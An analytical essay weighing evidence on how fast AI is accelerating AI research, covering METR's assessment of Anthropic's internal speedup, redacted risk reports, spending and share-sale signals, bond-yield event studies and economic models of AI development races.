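Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model said they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR got this figure from informal Slack polls and interviews. The Indian Express reports that it was double the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figure seems implausible at first, because if everyone works twelve times as fast, the models should improve much more than twice as fast.

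Even if researchers do some of their work twelve times as fast, they still have to wait for experiments, which run on a limited supply of chips. Cotra has worked out what this implies. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted version.

AI progress comes partly from training with more computing power and partly from better methods, which get more out of the same power. Suppose that each used to contribute 1 unit of progress a year, for a total of 2. If the total doubles to 4 while computing power keeps growing at the same rate, methods must contribute 3 units, so they must improve three times as fast. If methods originally contributed two-thirds of the total, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speedup and about AI's share of it.

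Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. In a simple version of the Cobb–Douglas model, which economists use for inputs that partly substitute for each other, both matter equally:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With the same computing power, tripling the rate of discovery takes nine times as much labour, and doubling it takes four times as much. Cotra then raises the requirement because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. She estimates a required gain of about 10 times, though she says it could be substantially more or less.

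In the other direction, twelve times the labour gives √12, or about 3.5 times the rate of discovery. If methods and computing power used to contribute equally, total progress is (3.5 + 1) ÷ 2, or about 2.2 times as fast, before allowing for new ideas becoming harder to find. So the staff reports and the benchmark trend agree fairly well.

The answer depends on the weights given to labour and experiments, so treating that fit as confirmation would be misleading. If labour counts for 30% of discovery and experiments for 70%, the same twelvefold gain speeds up total progress by only about 1.6 times. Nobody outside the companies has good evidence about which weights are right.

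Self-reports are also unreliable. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes a 2025 METR trial in which 16 experienced programmers did some tasks with AI tools and others without. They expected the tools to make them 24% faster. Afterwards they believed they had been 20% faster, but the tasks had taken 19% longer with AI. The tools were much weaker than today's, so that slowdown is out of date, but people may be no better now at judging how long a job would have taken them without AI.

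The square root reduces the effect of such errors. If Anthropic's staff exaggerate in the same proportion as those programmers did, their real gain is about 8 times instead of 12. Under Cotra's equal weights, that still gives a speedup of 1.9, and even a gain of 4 times would give 1.5.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, made a lower estimate from the amount of code that Anthropic merges. He assumed that each line was worth as much as before 2025, and all his models showed that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. Some of his colleagues disagree. Doubling researchers' output would speed up total progress by about 1.2 times, so his minimum is compatible with a much smaller acceleration than METR found.

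None of these figures requires AI to do research by itself. METR heard that the speedup came mainly from AI assisting people, although it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic claims that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at running well-specified experiments but is far behind them at choosing goals. Most of the remaining gap is in research taste.

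### The August risk report in public and in private

Anthropic publishes reports on the risks of its own models. In its 186-page report of 14 August, which covered the period to 15 July, the company said AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also said "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR used the private figures to calculate a speedup of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's main indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

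METR concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Anthropic can fairly reply that the public sentence matched its best estimate. But the sentence left out how close that estimate was to 2 and how unsure the company was, so a reader could easily have taken "not yet" to mean 1.3.

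The exact number mattered because of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when its models need stronger precautions. Under the version in force since July 2026, AI has "dramatically accelerated" progress if progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase is plausibly due to AI. Anthropic wrote in its prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

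METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is more cautious than the assessment, which was published the same day. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. A benchmark trend of 1.9 can't settle this, because the policy compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past, while METR compared it with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, which could be lower than that rate.

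*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security researcher's reading of the report, notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research "low" but seemed noticeably less sure than in earlier reports, because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. Once that happens, a developer has to rely on trends, surveys and judgement, which all leave more room for choosing a convenient number.

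Anthropic reported an estimate of 1.97 as less than 2, even though it was about to sell shares. If insiders' claims were mainly marketing, the company would probably have rounded up. Its wording fits the idea that safety rules give developers a reason to underrate their models, but nobody has shown that this was the motive, and caution about an uncertain estimate would have led to the same wording. Either way, a reader who discounted the August report as hype would have adjusted it in the wrong direction.

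### What the redactions leave unchecked

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied to METR on the day it published. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his post in full. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder for others to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would make the dangers worse.

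Both reasons are plausible and would lead to the same redactions, so we can't tell how much each one mattered. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, covering the speed of its progress and where it stands against its Responsible Scaling Policy. That analysis would be most useful if it gave both the estimate and its uncertainty, since the public August report left out the uncertainty.

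METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it, so the redactions don't bias METR's conclusions, but they do stop anyone else from finding a mistake. METR conceded that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. The team didn't fully agree either. Brinsa reports that most, but not all, of the METR staff who worked on the assessment thought progress had about doubled.

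Chan and Huamani explain in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR's estimate covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. The acceleration may be smaller on messy tasks, where it isn't clear what a good answer would look like. Deciding which research to do next is a messy task, so a doubling on benchmarks could bring an automated coder much closer without doing the same for a superhuman AI researcher.

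How much the assessment should change someone's mind depends on how likely METR would have been to reach the same conclusion if it were false. Suppose METR would report a doubling in 80% of cases where AI had sped up Anthropic's research by half or more, and in 15% of cases where AI had made almost no difference. METR's report would then have a likelihood ratio of a little over 5. Anthropic's own claim might have a ratio of 1.5, if the company would claim a large speedup in 90% of cases where there was one and 60% of cases where there was almost none. These percentages are guesses, but anyone who thinks METR's report adds nothing to Anthropic's claim has to believe that METR is about as likely as Anthropic to see a speedup that isn't there.

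All of this concerns a single company. It shows that the acceleration is possible, which makes it more believable elsewhere, but OpenAI or Google DeepMind could have different methods, bottlenecks and staff.

### Naam's case against acceleration

In September 2026, two months before METR's report, the technology writer Ramez Naam asked *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* Developers were claiming AI had transformed their research, but he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. He had reason to expect that if AI were speeding up AI research, some measure of that research would show a rise.

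He had good public evidence for his view. The frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index was climbing quickly but steadily. Zvi, who believes strongly in the acceleration, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change of pace.

METR's assessment weakens this argument because the acceleration is clearest when one includes models that Anthropic hadn't released, whose scores Naam couldn't have known. A steady public trend is therefore weaker evidence of steady progress than it was, but it is still some evidence, because a company can't hide a lasting acceleration forever. If Anthropic keeps up its present pace and its release lag stays about the same, its public models will start improving faster too. If they don't during 2027, Naam will have been more right than METR.

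A different version of his argument also still holds. A company can double its own pace by catching up with its rivals, even if the frontier moves no faster. The lower estimate of 1.4, which includes all developers' models, is roughly what we would expect if some of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. METR also had no access to OpenAI's research, so its findings don't address the flat results that Naam found there.

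### Developers' measures of their own research

Without an outside assessment, a reader has only the numbers that developers choose to publish about themselves. For example, Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

The rise is startling, but the index measures who does the work, not how fast it gets done. Claude could lead a quarter of the projects and still contribute little if those were the easy ones. It could also make everyone twice as fast without leading any projects, which is closer to what METR heard in its interviews. People still supervised the work that Claude led. Anthropic disclosed that it used its own models to rate who was leading. Those ratings may be accurate, but if newer models apply a looser standard for leading, the index will rise without any change in the research. Anthropic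 could easily check this by having people rate a random sample of the same projects.

In *Research acceleration*, from September 2026, OpenAI claims that by its own measurements it has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still set the priorities. Yet a person had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. A system that needs this much help can be very useful, but it couldn't be left to work alone for a week.

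| Measure | Result | Who measured it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| AECI trend since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier pace | METR, from Anthropic's scores | Progress on messy tasks |
| Same trend with all developers' models | 1.4 times | METR | Whether other developers tune more to benchmarks |
| Staff productivity | About 12 times | Anthropic's staff, by their own estimate | How long the work would have taken without AI |
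| Research that Claude "leads" | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | How much faster the research goes |
| "Automated research intern" | Reached in September 2026 | OpenAI | How much human help it needs on longer tasks |

OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "High" for self-improvement is another self-assessment, though one with consequences for the company. In the 2025 version of its safety framework, "High" meant a model that helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The next level, "Critical", meant full automation of AI research, or progress at about five times the 2024 pace for several months. If those definitions still apply, the rating places GPT-6.2 Astra somewhere between a useful tool and recursive self-improvement. That range could include both a company whose progress had doubled and one whose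 progress had barely changed.

More outside checks may be coming. In September, Anthropic promised to let third-party evaluators work inside the company on a continuing basis, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. McCandlish calls METR's assessment separate from that commitment but a good illustration of why such evaluators are useful. Their value will depend on the terms they work under. METR's right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted evidence mattered because without it readers would have taken the AECI trend for the whole case. An evaluator at OpenAI would need at least that right, access to unreleased models, and permission to publish an estimate of the speedup with its uncertainty. If several developers agreed to report the same measure, outsiders could also find out whether Anthropic is unusual.

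## Reading spending, share sales and resignations alongside words

What AI insiders do with their money and careers can be better evidence about AGI timelines than what they say. A man who tells his friends that house prices are about to crash loses little if he is wrong, but they have more reason to believe him if he sells his own house and rents a flat. He may still be selling for another reason, such as a divorce, and people likewise build data centres, sell shares and leave jobs for many reasons unrelated to AGI.

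### What makes a signal costly

The economist Michael Spence explained in his 1973 paper *Job Market Signaling* how an act can reveal something that words can't. In his model, employers don't know which applicants are productive. Suppose a productive worker is worth 2 to an employer and an unproductive one is worth 1. Each unit of education costs the productive worker 0.5 and the unproductive one, who finds studying harder, 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else, productive workers will study, because it raises their pay by 1 and costs them 0.75. Unproductive workers won't, because it would cost them 1.5. Employers can then use education to tell the two groups apart, even if studying teaches workers nothing.

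Expense alone wouldn't achieve this. If the degree cost both groups 0.75, everyone would get one and employers would learn nothing from it. So the size of a data centre, or of the fortune someone gave up, matters less than whether someone who did *not* expect AGI soon would have done the same.

### The odds at which heavy spending pays

Suppose a company spends *C* on chips and data centres. It gets back *R* if AGI doesn't arrive during their useful life, and *B* if it does. If the chance of AGI in that time is *p*, then

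expected return = p × B + (1 − p) × R

The spending breaks even when this equals *C*, which gives

p = (C − R) / (B − R)

If an investment costs 100 and returns 80 without AGI or 500 with it, the break-even probability of AGI is 20 ÷ 420, or about 5%. A company that gives AGI a 6% chance and one that gives it 90% would both invest. The spending rules out only the view that AGI is very unlikely, so it is weak evidence of a confident forecast.

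The answer depends mostly on how much the equipment would earn anyway:

| Return without AGI (R) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 50 | 11% |
| 80 | 5% |
| 100 | **0%** |

A cloud company that can rent its chips to ordinary businesses is near the bottom of this table. A start-up that borrows to build something only an AGI developer would want is near the top, so its spending is better evidence of what it believes. If competition cut the return with AGI from 500 to 200, the break-even probability in the main example would rise to 17%. But if competition instead meant that the company would lose 10 from its existing business by not building, it would need only a 2.4% chance of AGI to break even.

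*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) cites a model by Wachter and Wachter in which the big American technology companies' spending on AI, together with industry forecasts, implies high expected economic growth, though with large uncertainty. Expected growth is an average across possible outcomes, so it can be high even if AGI is unlikely. For example, someone who sees a 5% chance that AGI will raise growth to 30% a year, and otherwise expects 2%, has an average forecast of 3.4%, which would be remarkable for a rich country.

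### Contracts and projections to 2030

Anthropic has committed to paying for more than $70 billion of computing power over the next twelve months, more than $450 billion by 2030 and another $450 billion by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO* puts the company's revenue at $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. Spread over four years, $450 billion is about $113 billion a year, or 1.7 times that rate, and Anthropic must also pay its staff and other bills. But its quarterly revenue had just grown twelvefold in a year. It could plausibly meet these commitments by selling better coding tools, so *R* may be close to *C* even though the sums look like a bet on AGI.

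The timing of the payments is more informative than the total. Anthropic officially predicts "powerful AI" by early 2027, and a company sure of that would want as much computing power as possible immediately. Yet Anthropic has committed to spend less over the next twelve months than in an average year before 2030, and half the total is due in 2030 or later. This schedule suggests little urgency, but Anthropic may have bought all the computing power it could get, since power stations and chip factories take time to build.

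Its reported net loss of $80 billion in the first half of 2026 is weak evidence that it is betting on AGI. Business Today attributes the loss largely to the cost of computing. That seems inconsistent with commitments of a little over $70 billion for a whole year, so much of the loss probably came from something else, perhaps non-cash accounting charges.

Revenue projections also help show what a company's leaders expect. In September 2025 The Information reported that OpenAI expected to burn about $115 billion through 2029 and to have revenue of about $200 billion in 2030. That revenue would make it one of the largest companies in the world, but it is less than 0.2% of global output. If people earn half of global output, AI could do a tenth of their work by 2030, and one developer collected a tenth of the value of that work, that developer's revenue would be nearly $600 billion. OpenAI's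 projection was therefore low for a company that expected machines to outperform people at most economically valuable work well before 2030, unless it also expected slow adoption or fierce price competition.

The projection doesn't show that OpenAI's leaders privately expected AGI later. Lenders and investors want a plan that works in the most likely case, so an executive who gave AGI by 2028 a 30% chance could honestly have left it out of the projection. The projection is evidence that the leaders weren't nearly certain of early AGI, but it is little evidence against their having given it a one-in-three chance.

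### Why expected AGI should raise interest rates

Bond prices are an attractive alternative to developers' statements because bond investors aren't trying to recruit researchers or impress customers. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be high if investors expected transformative AI soon.

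People generally prefer to spread their spending over their lives. A medical student, for example, borrows because she expects to be richer later. If investors expected AI to go well, which the paper defines as global growth above 30% a year, they would expect to be much richer in ten years. Many would then want to borrow and few to lend, so interest rates would rise. Rates would also rise if investors expected AI to cause human extinction, because there would be little point in saving.

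A small example shows the size of the effect. Assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and ignore ordinary impatience. If consumption grows by 2% a year, it will be 1.22 times as high in ten years, so a dollar then is worth 1 ÷ 1.22, or 0.82, today. If growth jumps to 30% after five years, consumption will be 4.1 times as high and the dollar will be worth only 0.24. Investors who give the jump a 20% chance should value the dollar at

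0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.24 ≈ 0.70

This raises the ten-year real rate from 2% to about 3.6%. A 20% chance of extinction within the ten years would raise it to about 4.3%.

In their original post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real rates were low, which implied that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or the bond market was badly wrong. To show that rates respond to growth, they used inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates had tended to come before faster growth. They conceded that these data are only correlational and that the observations aren't independent, but they found similar results with inflation surveys covering 89 countries.

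Critics doubt the mechanism. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the effect on saving depends on the kind of economic growth. If AI brought new goods, such as a treatment that added thirty healthy years to a life, people might save more to afford them. Fear of extinction might also reduce saving less than the argument requires, because someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that the world will end still needs a pension in case it doesn't.

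Even the direction of the effect depends on the model. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Caleb Maresca assumes that wealthier households will control more of the future AI workforce. Households therefore compete to build up wealth beforehand, which raises interest rates without changing anyone's relative share. A year later he published another model in which AI makes the economy grow faster but lowers the rate on safe bonds.

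### What bond yields did when developers released models

Real rates have risen since the original post. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, report that estimates of the US neutral rate, the real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. This rise alone does not show that investors have begun to expect AGI.

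Interest rates have tended to fall when a developer releases an impressive model, whereas they should jump if expectations about AI were pushing them up. Christensen and Rudebusch looked at four estimates of the neutral rate over three-day windows around AI releases and found that the estimates fell by a combined 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points, so AI news didn't account for the rise in the neutral rate. News about government borrowing explained about a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle.

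The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered models from 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version used 30 release dates from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

They then divided the releases by whether the median date for general AI on Metaculus moved earlier (17 releases) or later (13) around them. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases where the date moved earlier.

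Thirty events over three years is a small sample. In a window of fifteen trading days on either side, after correcting for the many bonds tested, random timing would produce movements this large about 4% of the time. A second test, which makes no assumption about how developers time their releases, gives 8%. Neither test finds a significant result with thirty days on either side. The fall around the 17 "faster" releases is more robust, but it loses statistical significance when certain pairs or trios of those releases are left out.

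Taken literally, the simplest model implies that each release lowered expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or nearly 1.5 points across all 30 releases. It seems absurd that better AI would make investors stop expecting most of the growth that rich countries normally have. The model could also mean that each release cut the annual chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 points. Andrews and Farboodi find both numbers surprisingly large and consider other explanations.

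One explanation is that AI profits go to wealthy shareholders, who save much of what they gain and put some of it into safe bonds. Another, suggested in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* by Kung, Paron and Hanno Lustig, is that faster growth would help the American government repay its debts, which makes its bonds safer and lowers their yields. But the price of insurance against an American default moved little around the releases, which counts against the second explanation.

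Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) reports that bond yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers control, but rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download and run. This is roughly what one would expect if investors care about who will receive the profits from AI as well as how large they will be.

The event studies could also miss gradual changes in investors' expectations. The bond manager PIMCO notes that investors tend to price in a new model before its release, so the reaction on the day reflects only whether the model beat expectations. AI could therefore have contributed to the rise in rates between releases. But nobody can convert an interest rate into a date for AGI as long as economists disagree about whether good AI news should raise or lower yields. The tests do suggest that bond investors pay attention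 to AI, which is some evidence against the view that only the industry takes it seriously.

### The price of Anthropic's shares

On the evening of 18 November 2026, Anthropic priced its shares at $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). It went public the next day, and the shares opened at $111.50, for a value of about $2 trillion (Moran, 2026, *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*).

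The break-even formula also works for a share price. *C* becomes the market value, and *R* and *B* become what the company would be worth without and with early AGI. Suppose it would be worth $10 trillion with early AGI:

| Value without early AGI | Implied chance of early AGI at $1.5 trillion | Implied chance at $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | 11% | 16% |
| $1.2 trillion | 3% | 9% |
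| $1.5 trillion | **0%** | 6% |

Nobody knows which row is right. If Anthropic's revenue tripled from its present rate and investors valued the company at seven times sales, it would be worth about $1.4 trillion without AGI. A buyer at $83 could therefore have been expecting little more than a few more years of strong growth.

The first day's trading also shows how imprecise the price is. Anthropic gained about half a trillion dollars in value between Wednesday evening and Thursday's opening, and it is hard to believe that AGI had become so much more likely overnight. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut* offers a better explanation. Investors had ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, and the bankers gave priority to existing backers. Many other investors presumably had to buy on the open market. Anthropic and its founders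 had sold only about 5% of the company, so its most enthusiastic investors could set the price for all of it.

Nvidia agreed to buy $10 billion of the shares, but it sells the chips AI companies depend on, so it had a reason to invest whatever it thought about AGI. Some professional investors stayed away. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) quotes Will Hobbs of Brooks Macdonald, who called the valuation "too rich for our tastes" and cited unknowns such as the size of the market and how well Anthropic could defend its position. Someone who expected AGI in 2028 could share these ordinary business doubts.

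AGI might not be good for shareholders. Chow and colleagues point out that investors who feared extinction would pay less for shares. Faster growth would raise future profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make those profits worth less today. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's shares moved unusually around most of the releases they studied.

The price is good evidence that Anthropic's revenue is not about to collapse, since buyers staked tens of billions of dollars against that outcome. But it gives someone whose median estimate for AGI's arrival is 2040 very little reason to change that estimate.

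The decision to sell shares is no clearer a sign of what Anthropic's leaders believe. The company sold 5% of itself for about $79 billion, which would be very cheap if they were certain it would be worth $10 trillion within two years. But that money roughly covers the next twelve months of computing, and a company that needed it might sell shares regardless of what its leaders believed.

### Founders who sell and employees who leave

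Anthropic's seven co-founders each planned to sell about $260 million of shares in the offering, about 1.4% of their holdings, and keep more than $18 billion, according to Business Today. Someone who expected AGI next year would keep nearly everything in the hope of a much higher price, but so would a founder who believed in the company, wanted to keep his votes or didn't want to frighten new investors. Taking out a few hundred million dollars is also sensible whatever a founder expects to happen. If several of them had sold half their shares, it would have been harder to explain.

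Jacob Coxon gave up more relative to what he had. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher. His shares would have vested, or become his to keep, in early November, shortly before Anthropic went public. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left because of the danger from AI and the pressure to race. In his resignation post he wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all" before 2030 or so.

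This is a costly signal of sincerity, because an employee who was talking up the company to get rich would have stayed until November. Coxon still had a financial interest in AI through his shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but Zvi noted in November that Coxon had pledged to donate his equity.

The resignation is much weaker evidence about dates. "Could" is compatible with a 5% chance, and a principled person might refuse to work on something with a 5% chance of killing everyone. Coxon also told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety, and that he was worried about what competition would lead to. Although he had seen unusually capable models up close, the colleagues who stayed had seen them too.

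Selection is also a problem, because a dramatic resignation reaches millions of people while nobody hears about the employees who stay. Suppose that each employee has a 1 in 200 chance of resigning dramatically if staff privately think AGI is near, and a 1 in 600 chance if they don't. If we had picked Coxon at random and then watched him resign, the likelihood ratio would be 3. But in a company of 1,000 people, the chance of at least one such resignation is 99% if staff think AGI is near and 81% if they don't, so hearing about one has a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2. Counting the resignations would be more useful, since we would expect five in the first case and fewer than two in the second.

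Coxon's account of his colleagues' beliefs may be stronger evidence than his resignation, because some of them confirmed it. Fortune (2026) mentions two current employees who agreed with his post. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger's decision to stay doesn't show that he thinks the danger is remote, since he may think he can reduce it more from inside, and he may also like his job.

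Counting departures without arrivals gives an incomplete picture. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to start an education company, joined Anthropic in May 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes him as expecting the next few years to be "especially formative" for language models. He had an obvious reason to join if he thought AGI was two years away, but even if he thought it was fifteen years away, he could do interesting research at one of the few companies with enough computing power for it.

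## Judging whether competition brings the date forward

Competition between AI developers can speed up their research or merely lead them to release existing systems sooner. Only faster research brings a superhuman AI researcher closer, but executives tend to mention both together. For example, The Random Archivist paraphrases Pichai as telling analysts in October that AI was already improving Google's "training and release speed".

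Earlier releases can still bring transformative AI forward, and they earn revenue that pays for more chips. But they can also make AI progress look faster when it isn't.

### How a shorter release lag imitates faster progress

Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by 15 ECI points a year, and competition cuts the release lag from six months to two over that year. If the internal model starts the year at 160 points, the best public model starts at 152.5, because it is six months behind. By the end of the year the internal model is at 175 and the public one, two months behind, is at 172.5. The public frontier has gained 20 points, a third more than usual, although research went no faster.

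public gain = internal rate × (time elapsed + fall in the release lag)

| Lag at start of year | Lag at end of year | Public gain that year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6 months | 15 points |
| 6 months | 2 months | **20 points** |
| 2 months | 2 months | 15 points |
| 2 months | 6 months | 10 points |

The extra five points come only once. The lag is now two months, so releasing every model on the day it was ready would add only 2.5 more. Someone who extrapolated 20 points a year for three more years would expect a gain of 60 points, but the public would see 45, or at most 47.5 if the lag fell to zero.

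The last row of the table matters too, because developers sometimes hold models back for longer. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had kept its Mythos model from the public between February and June 2026. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its public models that spring would have underestimated its progress.

Outsiders can sometimes set an upper limit on the lag. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) gives June 2026 as the knowledge cutoff of Claude Fable 5.2, the date when its training data end. Anthropic released the model on 9 November and can hardly have finished training it before it had the last of the data, so the lag was probably about five months at most. Upper limits for several successive models would help show whether competition was shortening the lag.

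### What patent-race models predict

Economists have studied whether rivalry speeds up discovery since the 1970s, mostly with models of patent races, in which several firms look for the same invention and only the first to find it profits. In the simplest version, each firm has a fixed chance of success per year, spread evenly through the year, however long it has already been trying. Then

average wait = 1 ÷ (number of developers × yearly chance of success)

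A developer with a 10% chance each year of building AGI takes 10 years on average. If four such developers work independently, the first to succeed takes 2.5 years on average. Each developer works no faster, but one of the four is more likely to get lucky early than a single developer is.

Competition can also raise or lower each firm's effort, depending on how firms pay for research. In Glenn Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), firms commit their research money at the start. With more rivals, each firm is less likely to win and therefore spends less, though the invention still arrives sooner because there are more firms. Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed that one assumption in 1980, having firms pay as they go and stop once somebody wins. In their model, more rivals make each firm spend more.

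AI developers commit to some spending in advance and pay for the rest as they go. A contract for computing power that runs to 2030 is close to Loury's case, while salaries and the electricity for this month's experiments are closer to Lee and Wilde's. So the theory doesn't settle whether a fifth developer would make the other four try harder.

The assumption that the searches are independent matters more. If all four developers must wait for the same thing, such as a new generation of chips, and it has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the average wait is 10 years however many developers there are. Competition shortens only the part of the work that developers can do separately. If one developer would spend six years on the shared wait and four on separate work, four developers would cut the separate work to one year and the total from ten years to seven.

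Developers also compete for the same chips. If four developers split a supply that would otherwise have gone to one, the effect depends on how the chance of success grows with computing power. If it grows in proportion, each developer has a quarter of the original chance, and their combined chance is no higher than the single developer's. With diminishing returns, competition raises the combined chance. For example, if the chance grows with the square root of computing power, each developer keeps half of the original 10% a year, and together they have 20%.

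| Situation of the four developers | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Independent, each with as many chips as the lone developer | 2.5 years |
| One developer's chips split four ways, square-root returns | 5 years |
| One developer's chips split four ways, proportional returns | 10 years |
| All waiting for the same bottleneck | 10 years |

The truth is probably somewhere in the middle of this table. The leading developers hire from one another, read much of the same research and buy chips from a few suppliers, so they are far from independent. But rivalry also attracts investment that a lone developer might never have sought, so the supply of chips isn't fixed. I would be surprised if going from one developer to four made AGI arrive four times as fast, or if it made no difference.

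### What a common speed limit would change

Now that several developers exist, comparing how fast they move when they race and when they share a limit is more useful than comparing one developer with four. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) makes this comparison with a model of three labs going from an automated coder to a TED-AI. In the model, the labs take 18 months if they race and 69 months if they follow a common rule.

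Gan's model produced only the 69. He took the 18 months from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. He also assumed that racing labs would put half of their computing power into making models more capable, and set how strongly labs respond to the prize to match that share. Labs in the model have an incentive to go too fast because each gains commercially by arriving first and counts only its own share of the losses if a catastrophe destroys them all.

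In this model, a common rule must be drastic to cause a long delay. Because computing power keeps doubling every six months, cutting the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the period only from 18 months to 22. Solving Gan's formula for an end at 69 months gives a research share of about 0.06%. At that share, the labs almost stop improving their models and rely on the growth in chips.

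They accept this because Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which falls to about 4% under the rule. In his lower-risk case, he assumes 25% at full speed. If that chance is below about 12%, the labs don't choose the assumed racing speed, however sensitive they are to the prize, so a reader who thinks catastrophe is unlikely can't conclude much from the 69-month figure. The model also starts once an automated coder exists, so it can't show whether competition is bringing that milestone closer.

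### Trading safety for speed

A developer can also go faster by skipping precautions. *To regulate or not* (2019), which models an AI race, gives a higher speed to players who ignore safety procedures. Players who follow them lose some of their payoff and move at the normal speed.

The best-known model of this kind is an older one, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI, which works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams value their own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

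Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. By giving up a little safety, a team slightly raises its chance of winning, but also makes a disaster slightly more likely if it would have won anyway. These effects balance at

s = µ ÷ (e × n)

where *n* is the number of teams, or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. With *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, two teams take every precaution. Five teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which gives a 60% chance of disaster.

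The surprising result is about information. The same formulas can be worked for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's:

| Chance of disaster (µ = 2, e = 1) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any team's capability | **0%** | 60% |
| Each team knows only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Every team knows everyone's | 42% | 67% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader takes risks only if the second team is close behind. A weak team that knows only its own capability takes risks because it fears that another team is ahead. Either kind of knowledge can give a team a reason to cut corners, and Armstrong and colleagues found that total ignorance was never more dangerous than the alternatives. The order of the other two can change, and public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when there are two teams, enmity is low and *µ* is small.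 Extra teams usually add danger, but they can reduce it when each team knows only its own capability and *µ* is large, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

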